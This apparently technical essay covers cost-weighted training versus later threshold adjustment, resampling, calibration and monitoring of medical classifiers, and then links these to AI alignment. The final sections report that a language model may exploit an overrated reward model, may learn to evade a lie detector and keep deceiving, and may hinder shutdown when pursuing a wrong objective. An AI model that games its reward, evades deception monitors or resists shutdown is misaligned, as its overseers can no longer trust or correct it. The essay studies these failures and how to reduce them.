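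The X-rays came from a public collection of 112,120 chest images with automatically generated disease labels. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images with a single label, which could be "no finding", and used 70 per cent for training, 20 for testing and 10 for validation. The classifier was a 121-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. In separate experiments, they gave each of four diseases 99 times the weight of every other class. Pneumonia made up 0.3 per cent of the training images, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) 1.2 per cent, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) 2.4 per cent, and infiltration (an abnormal shadow in the lung) 10.5 per cent. Another experiment weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency.

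For photographs, they used a pretrained vision transformer with 86 million parameters and gave the extra weight to the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They scaled the weights so that a model that knew only the class frequencies would start with the same expected loss under both methods. This prevents a difference in gradient size alone from deciding the result.

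The table gives averages over five runs, each at its best point during training. Utility is the average value of the decisions, where a correct decision is worth the weight of its class. Lower losses and higher utilities are better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
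| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| All, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment had a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven experiments. The reduction ranged from 1.4 per cent for infiltration to 27 per cent for cats. In every experiment except infiltration, even the worst run with later adjustment beat the best run with weighted training. For pneumonia, later adjustment had a lower loss after each of the 40 training epochs.

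The effect on decisions was smaller. Utility rose by 5.8 per cent for pneumonia and did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. This is to be expected, since many changes in probability do not cross a threshold. The adjustment was essential. Without it, networks with ordinary training did worse on the weighted loss for pneumonia than those with weighted training.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing a classifier's task into learning how likely each class is and using those probabilities to choose a prediction. Weights of 99 to 1 lead to the right choice, but they also make a high prediction for the favoured class nearly optimal at most probabilities, so learning more about an image reduces the loss by less.

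For example, suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a pattern in the X-ray divides the patients into two equal groups in which the probability of disease is 0.1 and 0.9. Learning the pattern removes 53 per cent of the ordinary cross-entropy, but only 31 per cent of the cross-entropy with 99-to-1 weights. Multiplying all the weights by a constant would not raise the 31 per cent, because the starting loss and the reduction would change by the same factor.

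But the same calculation can favour weighting when a disease is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have the disease, and a pattern divides all patients into two equal groups with disease probabilities of 0.001 and 0.019. Learning the pattern removes 9 per cent of the ordinary loss and 21 per cent of the weighted loss. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting increases the reward for learning at extreme probabilities. Pneumonia made up only 0.3 per cent of their training images, so the two-class account does not readily explain why weighting did worse on that task. Autor and colleagues expect the distortion to be greater with many classes, but do not isolate this effect.

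Sampling noise is another possible cause. The training set contained only about 200 images of pneumonia, and after weighting they made up nearly a quarter of the total weight. By a standard approximation, an average with these weights is as noisy as an ordinary average over a twentieth as many images. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more efficient, and reject it because unweighted networks did worse than weighted ones when nobody adjusted their predictions. This does not rule out noise, since a noisy prediction of the right quantity can be more useful than a precise prediction of the wrong one. But noise does not explain everything, because the same approximation gives about an eighth for both infiltration and cats, and later adjustment helped far more with cats.

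The evidence covers two kinds of image task, and all but one of the experiments used the 99-to-1 ratio. The best point in each run was chosen on the test set, which makes the results for both methods look somewhat too good. Autor and colleagues published the work as a working paper without peer review. In an earlier study of pneumonia as a two-class problem, three of the four researchers had found a small but statistically significant difference in the same direction. They also cite a 2022 comparison of two-class methods, which concluded that including error costs in the decision matters more than whether they are included during training or afterwards.

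A developer can repeat the comparison with only one extra training run and a formula. Adjusting later lets one network serve users with different error costs.

### Rare classes

Developers also weight or resample their data simply because one class is rare. They may delete common examples (undersampling), copy rare ones (oversampling), or create artificial examples of the rare class. SMOTE, the best-known method for creating them, places each new example on the line between a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours of the same class.

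van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, show what balancing does to a medical model. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in 20 per cent of cases. A logistic regression on the original data, with a threshold of 0.5, detected 31 per cent of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96 per cent of the benign ones. Balancing the classes brought both figures to around 75 per cent, and so did leaving the data alone and lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training set. Balancing did not improve the model's ability to rank patients by risk.

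Balancing the classes made the predicted probabilities too high. Raising the share of malignant cases from 19.2 to 50 per cent should add log(0.808/0.192), or 1.44, to every score, which turns a true risk of 0.20 into 0.51. The measured shifts were between 1.32 and 1.50. At a threshold of 0.3 or higher, using these probabilities to decide whom to treat would have been worse than treating nobody, if the costs of errors were those that the threshold implies.

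*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. The outcomes ranged from low blood sugar in intensive care, in 1.85 per cent of cases, to diabetes, in 35 per cent. The team invited the original developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the mix of classes. The main measure of ranking was the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher prediction than a random patient without it. ROC-AUC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE, though the change with undersampling was not statistically significant. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, so the probabilities became less accurate.

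*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) is more favourable to SMOTE. In tests on five public data sets with two kinds of tree-based model, SMOTE raised the ECE by only 0.009, and Liu judges that the improvement in ranking typically outweighs this increase. Undersampling did far more damage. On a data set with 70 common examples for every rare one, it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because so few training examples remained. Recalibration on labelled data repaired most of the harm. The formula for reversing a change in class frequencies worked for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes the distribution of examples within the rare class.

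Much of SMOTE's good reputation depends on how researchers measured success. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey that relied on AI systems for much of its coding of papers, also compared SMOTE with training on the original data. SMOTE did better in 83.5 per cent of pairings of data set and learning method when the measure was the G-mean, which combines the detection rates for the two classes at one threshold. It did better in 49.7 per cent when the measure was ROC-AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. For random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods based on decision trees, tuning the threshold gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE.

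The survey also found that none of the 71 experimental studies it examined measured calibration, and that in 68 of the 69 papers proposing a method, the proposed method ranked best. Some independent evidence for resampling comes from a 2019 benchmark on 104 data sets, described in the survey, in which SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. That benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds. Resampling may therefore help weaker learning methods, while strong ones gain little beyond what a tuned threshold could provide.

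The survey describes a compromise for deep networks that must learn many rare classes. Developers train the features on the natural mix of classes, then retrain only the final classifier on a balanced mix. The later adjustment of Autor and colleagues is similar.

### Other places and other times

How well a threshold works depends on how common each class is where people use it. Suppose a model detects 75 per cent of ill people and correctly clears 78 per cent of healthy people. In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients are ill, 46 per cent of its alarms are correct. In general screening where 1 per cent of people are ill, only about 3 per cent of the same model's alarms are correct.

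If only the frequency of the disease differs, Elkan gives an exact correction. Write the odds of a probability p as p/(1 − p). Then

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new frequency / odds of the old frequency)

A patient with a probability of 0.5 in the specialist clinic would have a probability of 0.039 in screening. With the 99-to-1 costs, the patient would be treated in either setting. With a 10-to-1 ratio, the threshold is 0.091, so the patient would be treated only in the clinic.

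The formula assumes that ill patients look the same in both places, and that healthy patients do too. This assumption often fails. In the chest X-ray task that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease all changed together. The networks for diabetic eye disease described earlier became less consistent on a new type of camera. A hospital therefore needs labelled cases of its own before it relies on a model it has bought.

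Developers need a separate test of how well a classifier handles changes over time. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used data on ovarian tumours from three periods between 1999 and 2012 and split it at random. A random split is suitable for comparing training methods, but it does not measure how well a model built in 2005 would have worked in 2012. To measure that, a developer would train on the earlier periods and test on the last.

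Even a test at a single site can give misleading results if information leaks from the test set into training. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites a 2021 investigation of studies that predicted premature birth, more than 20 of which had reported near-perfect results. These studies had oversampled before separating the test data, so some artificial training examples were very similar to test cases. When the investigators separated the test data first, performance fell sharply.

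Repeated measurements create a similar danger. One of the data sets that Andersen and colleagues used contains 27,829 weeks of blood sugar readings from 205 people. If a developer divided such data by week, most people would appear on both sides of the split, and a model could do well by recognising them. Dividing the data by person avoids this.

### Results for subgroups

A good average can conceal a group for which the classifier mostly fails, as the results on blond men in CelebA showed. Such failures are harder to detect when the serious mistakes concern a rare class, because a small group contains few examples of it. In a test on 10,000 patients, of whom 1 per cent are ill, a subgroup of 500 would include only about five ill people. If the classifier detects four of the five, its true detection rate for this group could plausibly be anything from 28 to 99 per cent.

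A random test sample is thus too small to measure the subgroup's detection rate. The developer can collect extra positive cases from the subgroup to measure it, then calculate the cost of errors using the frequency of positive cases in normal use. The developer should report detection and false alarm rates at the threshold users will apply, since a classifier that is equally accurate for two groups at a threshold of 0.5 may perform very differently for them at 0.01.

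### Calibration after a change

Of the methods that Roschewitz and colleagues compared, two changes to training worked best for users who cannot recalibrate: label smoothing, and entropy regularisation, which rewards spreading probability more evenly over the classes. Combining the two was more reliable than using either alone. For networks trained from scratch, the combination gave the lowest ECE on changed images in seven of the eight tasks, and in two tasks it halved the ECE of ordinary cross-entropy.

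These results concern the confidence in the predicted class, averaged over all images. A user with a threshold of 0.01 needs to check a much narrower range, the predicted probabilities close to 0.01. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 1 per cent, about ten should be ill, but by chance the number could easily be four or sixteen. A hospital would need several thousand such patients to notice that the true risk had risen from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

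### Attacks at the threshold in use

Changing the threshold also changes how far an attacker has to move an input. In the earlier linear example with 10,000 entries and weights of size 0.01, an input with a score of 2 lost its correct label when every entry changed by 0.02. If the user lowers the probability threshold from 0.5 to 0.01, the attacker must bring the score down to −4.60, which takes a change of 0.066 per entry.

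The lower threshold protects against missed cases but makes it easier to cause false alarms deliberately. At the old threshold, it took a change of 0.05 per entry to turn an ordinary email with a score of −5 into a false alarm. At the lower threshold, it takes only 0.004. This helps anyone who wants to flood a hospital or a mail provider with false alarms.

Tests of robust accuracy count all errors equally at the usual threshold, so they do not measure either change. A useful test applies the threshold the classifier uses in practice, attacks in both directions across it, and weights each kind of successful attack by the cost of the resulting error. The attacks must also be designed for the whole system, including any step that rejects unusual inputs, because a defence such as guided complement entropy can look strong until it is tested with a better attack.

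### Handing cases to a person

Many systems can pass a case to an expert. Suppose that a review costs r units and always gives the right answer, while a false alarm still costs 1 and a missed case 99. A review is the cheapest choice when r is below both 99p and 1 − p, so the system should hand over cases with

r/99 < p < 1 − r

If a review costs half as much as a false alarm, this range runs from 0.005 to 0.5, which is far from symmetrical. A common rule is to hand over every case in which the most probable class has a probability below some limit, such as 0.9. With p = 0.02, the predicted probability that the patient is healthy is 98 per cent, so this rule would dismiss the case, at an expected cost of 1.98 units compared with 0.5 for a review.

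Experts also make mistakes, and they may not have time to review every case in the range. If they can review only some, they should get the cases where a review saves the most. The saving is the smaller of 99p and 1 − p, minus r. It is greatest at the threshold of 0.01, where acting and not acting have the same expected cost.

None of this works if the probabilities do not distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones, as with classifier D in an earlier example.

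### Watching a classifier in use

After deployment, the errors that matter most can be the hardest to detect. The study of ovarian tumours included only women who had an operation, because the researchers needed tissue to tell whether a tumour was malignant. A hospital that operates only when its classifier gives an alarm would likewise get tissue only from those patients, so it would discover false alarms but hardly any of the cancers the classifier missed.

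The remedy is to examine a random sample of the cases the classifier dismissed. The sample must be large when the threshold is low. If two in 1,000 dismissed patients are ill, a sample of 1,000 will contain four or more ill patients about 14 per cent of the time, so four missed cases in one sample are only weak evidence that the rate has doubled.

Outcomes can also arrive late, or change because of the decision. A prediction of death within 48 hours can be checked after two days, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a customer repays a loan. If doctors treat a patient after an alarm and the patient recovers, the record may look like a false alarm. Retraining on such records would lead the next classifier to rate similar patients as low-risk.

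While it waits for labels, a hospital can track the share of cases above the threshold and the average predicted probability. A sudden change in either may come from a new scanner, a different mix of patients or a real outbreak, and the hospital cannot tell which from these numbers alone. It then has to label a fresh sample before it recalibrates, because correcting for a higher frequency of disease would make the predictions worse if the scanner caused the change.

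## Is the objective wrong, or was it badly learned?

When a classifier fails in use, the developer must decide what to fix. The objective may have been wrong, training may have missed a better solution that the objective allowed, or the model may have been incapable of the task. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about which diagnosis fits adversarial examples. They care because they worry about similar failures in far more capable systems.

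### Failures of ability and failures of aim

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) distinguishes two ways in which a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, can fail in a new situation. It may break down and achieve nothing useful, or it may remain competent but achieve something other than the base objective, which is the one the developers trained it on. For example, a delivery robot in an unfamiliar building might get stuck because it lacks ability, or it might cross the building skilfully and hand every parcel to the wrong person because it has the wrong aim.

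Mikulik considers the wrong objective more dangerous, because a capable system might hinder people who try to shut it down. For some systems, being totally confused in new situations would be better than competently pursuing the wrong objective. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report what they call the first explicit demonstrations of this failure, in agents that learn from rewards.

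The distinction is less clear for a classifier. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for an example of a failure of ability that was not also a failure of aim. Another offered an adversarial image of a panda, arguing that an image classifier contains no mesa-optimiser, so its failures can only be failures of ability. The first reader replied that one could equally describe the objective as "classify pandas accurately" and say that the network had failed to adopt it.

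A third comment attributes adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, to the extent that they are not a problem of ability. Under this law, a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it. For instance, exam results reflect pupils' knowledge less well when schools teach only what the exam covers. According to the comment, using non-robust features improves cross-entropy on the training distribution. The loss also gives no incentive to be fully robust, so a network may keep non-robust features that hardly help it.

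Lawrence Chan almost certainly wrote the comment. The commenter had worked on *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) and names Anca Dragan, one of its four authors, as their PhD adviser. MATS, a research training programme, also lists Dragan as one of Chan's two advisers in its profile *Lawrence Chan*.

### Two pairs of similar terms

Outer alignment means that the training objective captures what people want. Inner alignment means that a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for ways to meet an objective, pursues the training objective and not another. Under this strict definition, a classifier that does no such search cannot have an inner alignment problem. Chan likewise says that adversarial examples are not a case of inner misalignment, which leaves the objective or the model's ability as the explanation.

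Autor and colleagues define a similar pair of terms that applies to any classifier. A loss achieves external alignment if training on it produces a model that, with a suitable decision rule, maximises the user's expected utility. It achieves internal alignment if training on it produces the model that does best on that same loss. (The printed definition uses the word "maximizes", but the rest of the paper makes clear that a lower loss is better.) Their weighted loss did not achieve internal alignment, because networks trained without the weights scored better on it after adjustment.

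They also borrow "inner" and "outer" from the alignment literature but use them differently. Their outer problem is learning how likely each class is, and their inner problem is turning those probabilities into predictions that reflect how serious each kind of error is. An outer failure therefore means that the model learned too little about the classes, rather than the usual meaning that someone chose a poor objective.

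Autor and colleagues point out that if a model could learn perfectly, the user would only have to adjust its predictions afterwards to get the best possible decisions. Imagining perfect learning can therefore help distinguish a bad objective from bad learning.

### One test for every failure

Suppose a developer keeps the same loss, type of model and training distribution, but has unlimited examples and minimises the expected loss perfectly. If the failure would disappear, the objective favoured a good solution, and limited data or imperfect optimisation caused the failure. If the failure would remain, collecting more of the same data and training for longer cannot fix it.

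The table applies this test to the main failures described so far. The last column gives what a perfect minimiser would do.

| Failure | Would it disappear? | What the loss favours |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence after long training on a fixed set | yes | true probabilities |
| Memorised wrong labels, with errors spread evenly | yes for decisions, no for probabilities | frequencies of the recorded labels |
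| Redundant shortcut that sometimes fails in training | yes | correct answers on the exceptions |
| Worse predictions from weighted training | yes | the same decisions as later adjustment |
| One-weight model with three errors out of four | no | the rule with three errors |
| Informative shortcut, such as surgical ink | no | using the shortcut |
| Mistakes with unequal costs | no, but a new threshold corrects it | true probabilities |
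| Images from a camera absent from training | no | no particular answer |
| Adversarial training where neighbourhoods overlap | no | scores near zero in the overlap |
| Small changes that flip the decision | disputed | depends on the features |
| Large changes that the classifier ignores | disputed | depends on the training distribution |

The answers about probabilities assume that the model can represent the true probabilities. The answer about the redundant shortcut also assumes that the training distribution contains examples where the shortcut fails. Unlimited data would then include more of these examples than the model could memorise, so it would have to use the stable feature. If the shortcut never failed in training, a classifier that used only the shortcut could reach the same loss as one that used only the stable feature.

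A failure that survives the test can still have different causes. The one-weight model fails because it is too limited, since adding an offset removed all its errors without changing the loss. Neither a bigger model nor another consistent loss would stop the skin-lesion classifier from relying on surgical ink. The objective is to blame there only if "objective" means the loss together with the distribution over which the developer averages it.

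### Small changes that flip the decision

The dispute about small changes is partly about what the robust features in an image reveal. In the earlier example, faint patterns identify the class 95 per cent of the time and a robust feature does so 85 per cent of the time. The lowest expected cross-entropy is 0.199 with the patterns alone and 0.423 with the robust feature alone. A classifier that minimised cross-entropy perfectly would rely mainly on the patterns, which an attacker could exploit. This supports Chan's diagnosis, because minimising cross-entropy makes the classifier worse at what its users want.

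If the robust feature always identifies the class, using the patterns no longer lowers the loss. In the earlier example with 10,000 training inputs, the robust and fragile networks have the same cross-entropy, 0.313. Adding more copies of those inputs would leave the two losses equal, so the fragility persists under the test. But the preference for the fragile network came from gradient descent rather than the loss.

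Chan's comment covers both situations, but Goodhart's law applies only when non-robust features lower the loss. If a robust and a non-robust solution have equal losses, minimizing the loss does not require giving up robustness.

It is hard to tell which situation applies to photographs. People can name the object in most of them without the faint patterns, so robust features may be enough in principle. But a particular network may be unable to extract those features as well as people do, and then the patterns lower its loss. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues say that models don't necessarily learn useful non-robust features just because the data contains them, and that perhaps only some architectures can. They still think the data is part of the reason models learn them.

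Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, quantifies the earlier objection to the randomly relabelled images, attributing at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy to leftover robust features. The fixed-order version can instead be used to argue that non-robust features are useful.

Some adversarial examples arise because a network has not fully learned a sound objective, and they would disappear if it minimised the loss perfectly. Justin Gilmer and co-authors trained a network to separate points on two spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on ten million new ones. But most axes of its ellipsoidal boundary wrongly ended inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, which slightly raised the expected loss.

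### Large changes that the classifier ignores

The same reasoning applies to the hand-made rule that ignored one of 100 coordinates. The altered points that it misclassifies lie on the outer sphere, which is part of the training distribution, so a perfect minimiser would classify them correctly.

However, a classifier could not learn this from any real training set. The rule is wrong on fewer than one in 10²⁶ random outer points, so even if each mistake added 10 nats to the loss, correcting them all would lower the expected loss by less than 10⁻²⁵ nats. The right rule does have a lower expected loss, but the difference is too small to have any practical effect.

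The expected loss does not depend on how a classifier labels inputs outside the training distribution. The pictures that Jacobsen and colleagues made by swapping nuisance variables need not resemble anything in the training set. If they don't, two classifiers can have the same expected loss and disagree about all of these pictures. Even an unlimited number of ordinary photographs would not determine which classifier training produces.

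### When a lack of ability looks like a wrong aim

Chan also considers the argument that alignment requires ability, since a model that is too limited cannot know what its users want. He gives a clearer example of missing ability, a robot that plans by searching. The robot may have the right reward function and still behave badly because its search cannot find a good plan. He says Dragan told him this also happens in the planners of real self-driving cars.

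Developers can sometimes compensate for a weak search by changing the objective. Jain and colleagues study robots that plan only a short way ahead and replan at every step, and they challenge the common assumption that such a planner should minimise the true cost of the task. The weighted-training result of Autor and colleagues is a similar case for classifiers. A developer who gets better results from a new objective therefore cannot conclude that the old one misstated what people wanted.

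Any lack of ability can also be redescribed as a wrong aim. If an observer assumes that a poor planner plans perfectly, the reward they infer from its behaviour will differ from the one it was given. This is a problem for a measure that one reader of Mikulik proposed, which is to infer a system's aim from its behaviour in a new situation, train a fresh system on that aim, and count the training steps the fresh system needs to do as well as the original. If the original system plans badly, the inferred aim may be wrong.

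Chan thinks we shouldn't treat every failure as a failure of aim, because people usually have more evidence than behaviour alone. Fine-tuning or prompting can show whether a model has an ability it was not using. Deep Feature Reweighting, which counters shortcuts by retraining only the last layer, amounts to a test of this kind. Its success on Waterbirds implies that the earlier layers had already extracted most of the features the task required. The original classifier had given those features the wrong weights.

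The diagnosis affects what developers should expect from larger models. Chan suggests that failures of ability may disappear with scale while failures of alignment become worse. The evidence on image classifiers is mixed. When shape and texture point to different classes, people choose by shape 96 per cent of the time. A 22-billion-parameter vision transformer does so 87 per cent of the time, more than any earlier model. Size may not be the cause, since researchers were also changing their training methods to reduce reliance on texture. In the adversarial training results, the largest TRADES network on CIFAR-10 had robust accuracy less than two points higher than the smallest.

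High ability does not guarantee robustness either. In 2022, Wang and co-authors trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although training it took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

### Image classification as a small alignment problem

Some researchers argue that robust image classification is a small version of the alignment problem. People can recognise a tortoise but cannot write down the rule they use, so developers convey it through labelled examples. Human values are also easier to apply than to state, and developers convey them through examples and ratings. In both cases, the model's output may match people's judgments on almost every ordinary input and still be wrong on rare inputs that a deliberate search can find but tests on a fixed set of examples would miss.

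On this view, image classification is a good place to develop solutions because it has clear benchmarks and a narrower task. But Nicholas Carlini told an AI safety workshop in 2024 that his field had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial machine learning in ten years and had made no progress. He said alignment researchers had a harder problem and less time.

One objection to comparing classifiers with planning systems is that a fixed image classifier, like the one in the panda example, has no aims, so it cannot competently pursue the wrong one or resist correction. Making the classifier perfectly robust would not show whether a planning system had adopted the right objective. The comparison is therefore useful for studying errors that someone else searches for, but much less useful for studying a system that searches to pursue its own aims.

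Others object that classifiers perform only the first stage of perception. A person who sees something strange can look again, reason about it or ask someone, whereas a standard classifier answers after a single pass. Adding such checks might help, but each learned check would also need to withstand attacks.

There is also evidence that adversarial training can bring networks closer to human perception. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained networks to resist image changes of Euclidean length up to 10, then attacked them with changes of length up to 30. Typical ImageNet photographs differ from one another by about 130. The attacks also changed which animals or objects people reported seeing in pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of length 30 had no effect. This gives some support to the view that better training can fix the problem, but the networks may still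 have made errors that people do not make.

Many categories may be harder to classify than animals. A tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds, so the boundary between profitable and unprofitable plans could be extremely irregular. This irregularity matters little for a typical plan, but an adversary can choose a plan close to the boundary.

### Reward models

The comparison is closest for reward models, which developers use to train language models on human preferences. A person compares two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and its loss on the comparison is usually

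log(1 + exp(−(r of the chosen answer − r of the rejected answer)))

This is two-class cross-entropy, with the difference between the two rewards as the score margin. Nar and colleagues proposed a loss of the same form for pairs of examples. After training the reward model, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the language model can learn to produce such answers.

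Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets a reward 2 units higher than the others, which are all good and get equal rewards. About one random comparison in 5,000 includes a bad answer, so these mistakes add only about 0.0004 nats to the average cross-entropy. A developer who generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will get a bad one 0.16 per cent of the time for N = 16, but 63 per cent of the time for N = 10,000.

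Developers usually limit how far training can move the language model from its original behaviour. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original answer probabilities. In this example, the best policy under that objective multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(2/β). The share of bad answers is 0.07 per cent for β = 1, 69 per cent for β = 0.2 and over 99.99 per cent for β = 0.1. Like the allowed distance ε in adversarial training, the penalty limits the search for the classifier's mistakes.

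Unlimited data would correct some reward-model failures but not others. Enough comparisons would correct the overrated answers in this example, because they occur in the training distribution. More comparisons would not correct for the raters' own mistakes. If raters prefer confident answers even when they are wrong, a reward model that perfectly minimises cross-entropy learns to reward confidence, just as the skin-lesion classifier learned to use ink. Training the language model can also produce answers unlike any the raters compared. Developers can collect new comparisons as the answers change, but training may expose new errors in the reward model faster than people can label them.

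Adversarial training is harder to apply to written answers than to photographs. A developer can assume that a small enough change to a photograph won't change its correct label. Adding the word "not" to an answer is also a small change, but it can make a correct answer wrong, so people would have to judge many of the altered answers.

In June 2025, researchers reported a related result from using lie detectors in preference training for language models. A lie detector is also a classifier, and the risk was that the models would learn to evade it and go on deceiving. The training reduced deception under three conditions: the detector caught a large share of lies, the penalty for moving away from the original model was strong, and the training method was off-policy, meaning it learned from answers the current model had not produced. A high detection rate leaves the model fewer detector mistakes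 to exploit. The other two conditions make it harder for training to find the mistakes that remain.
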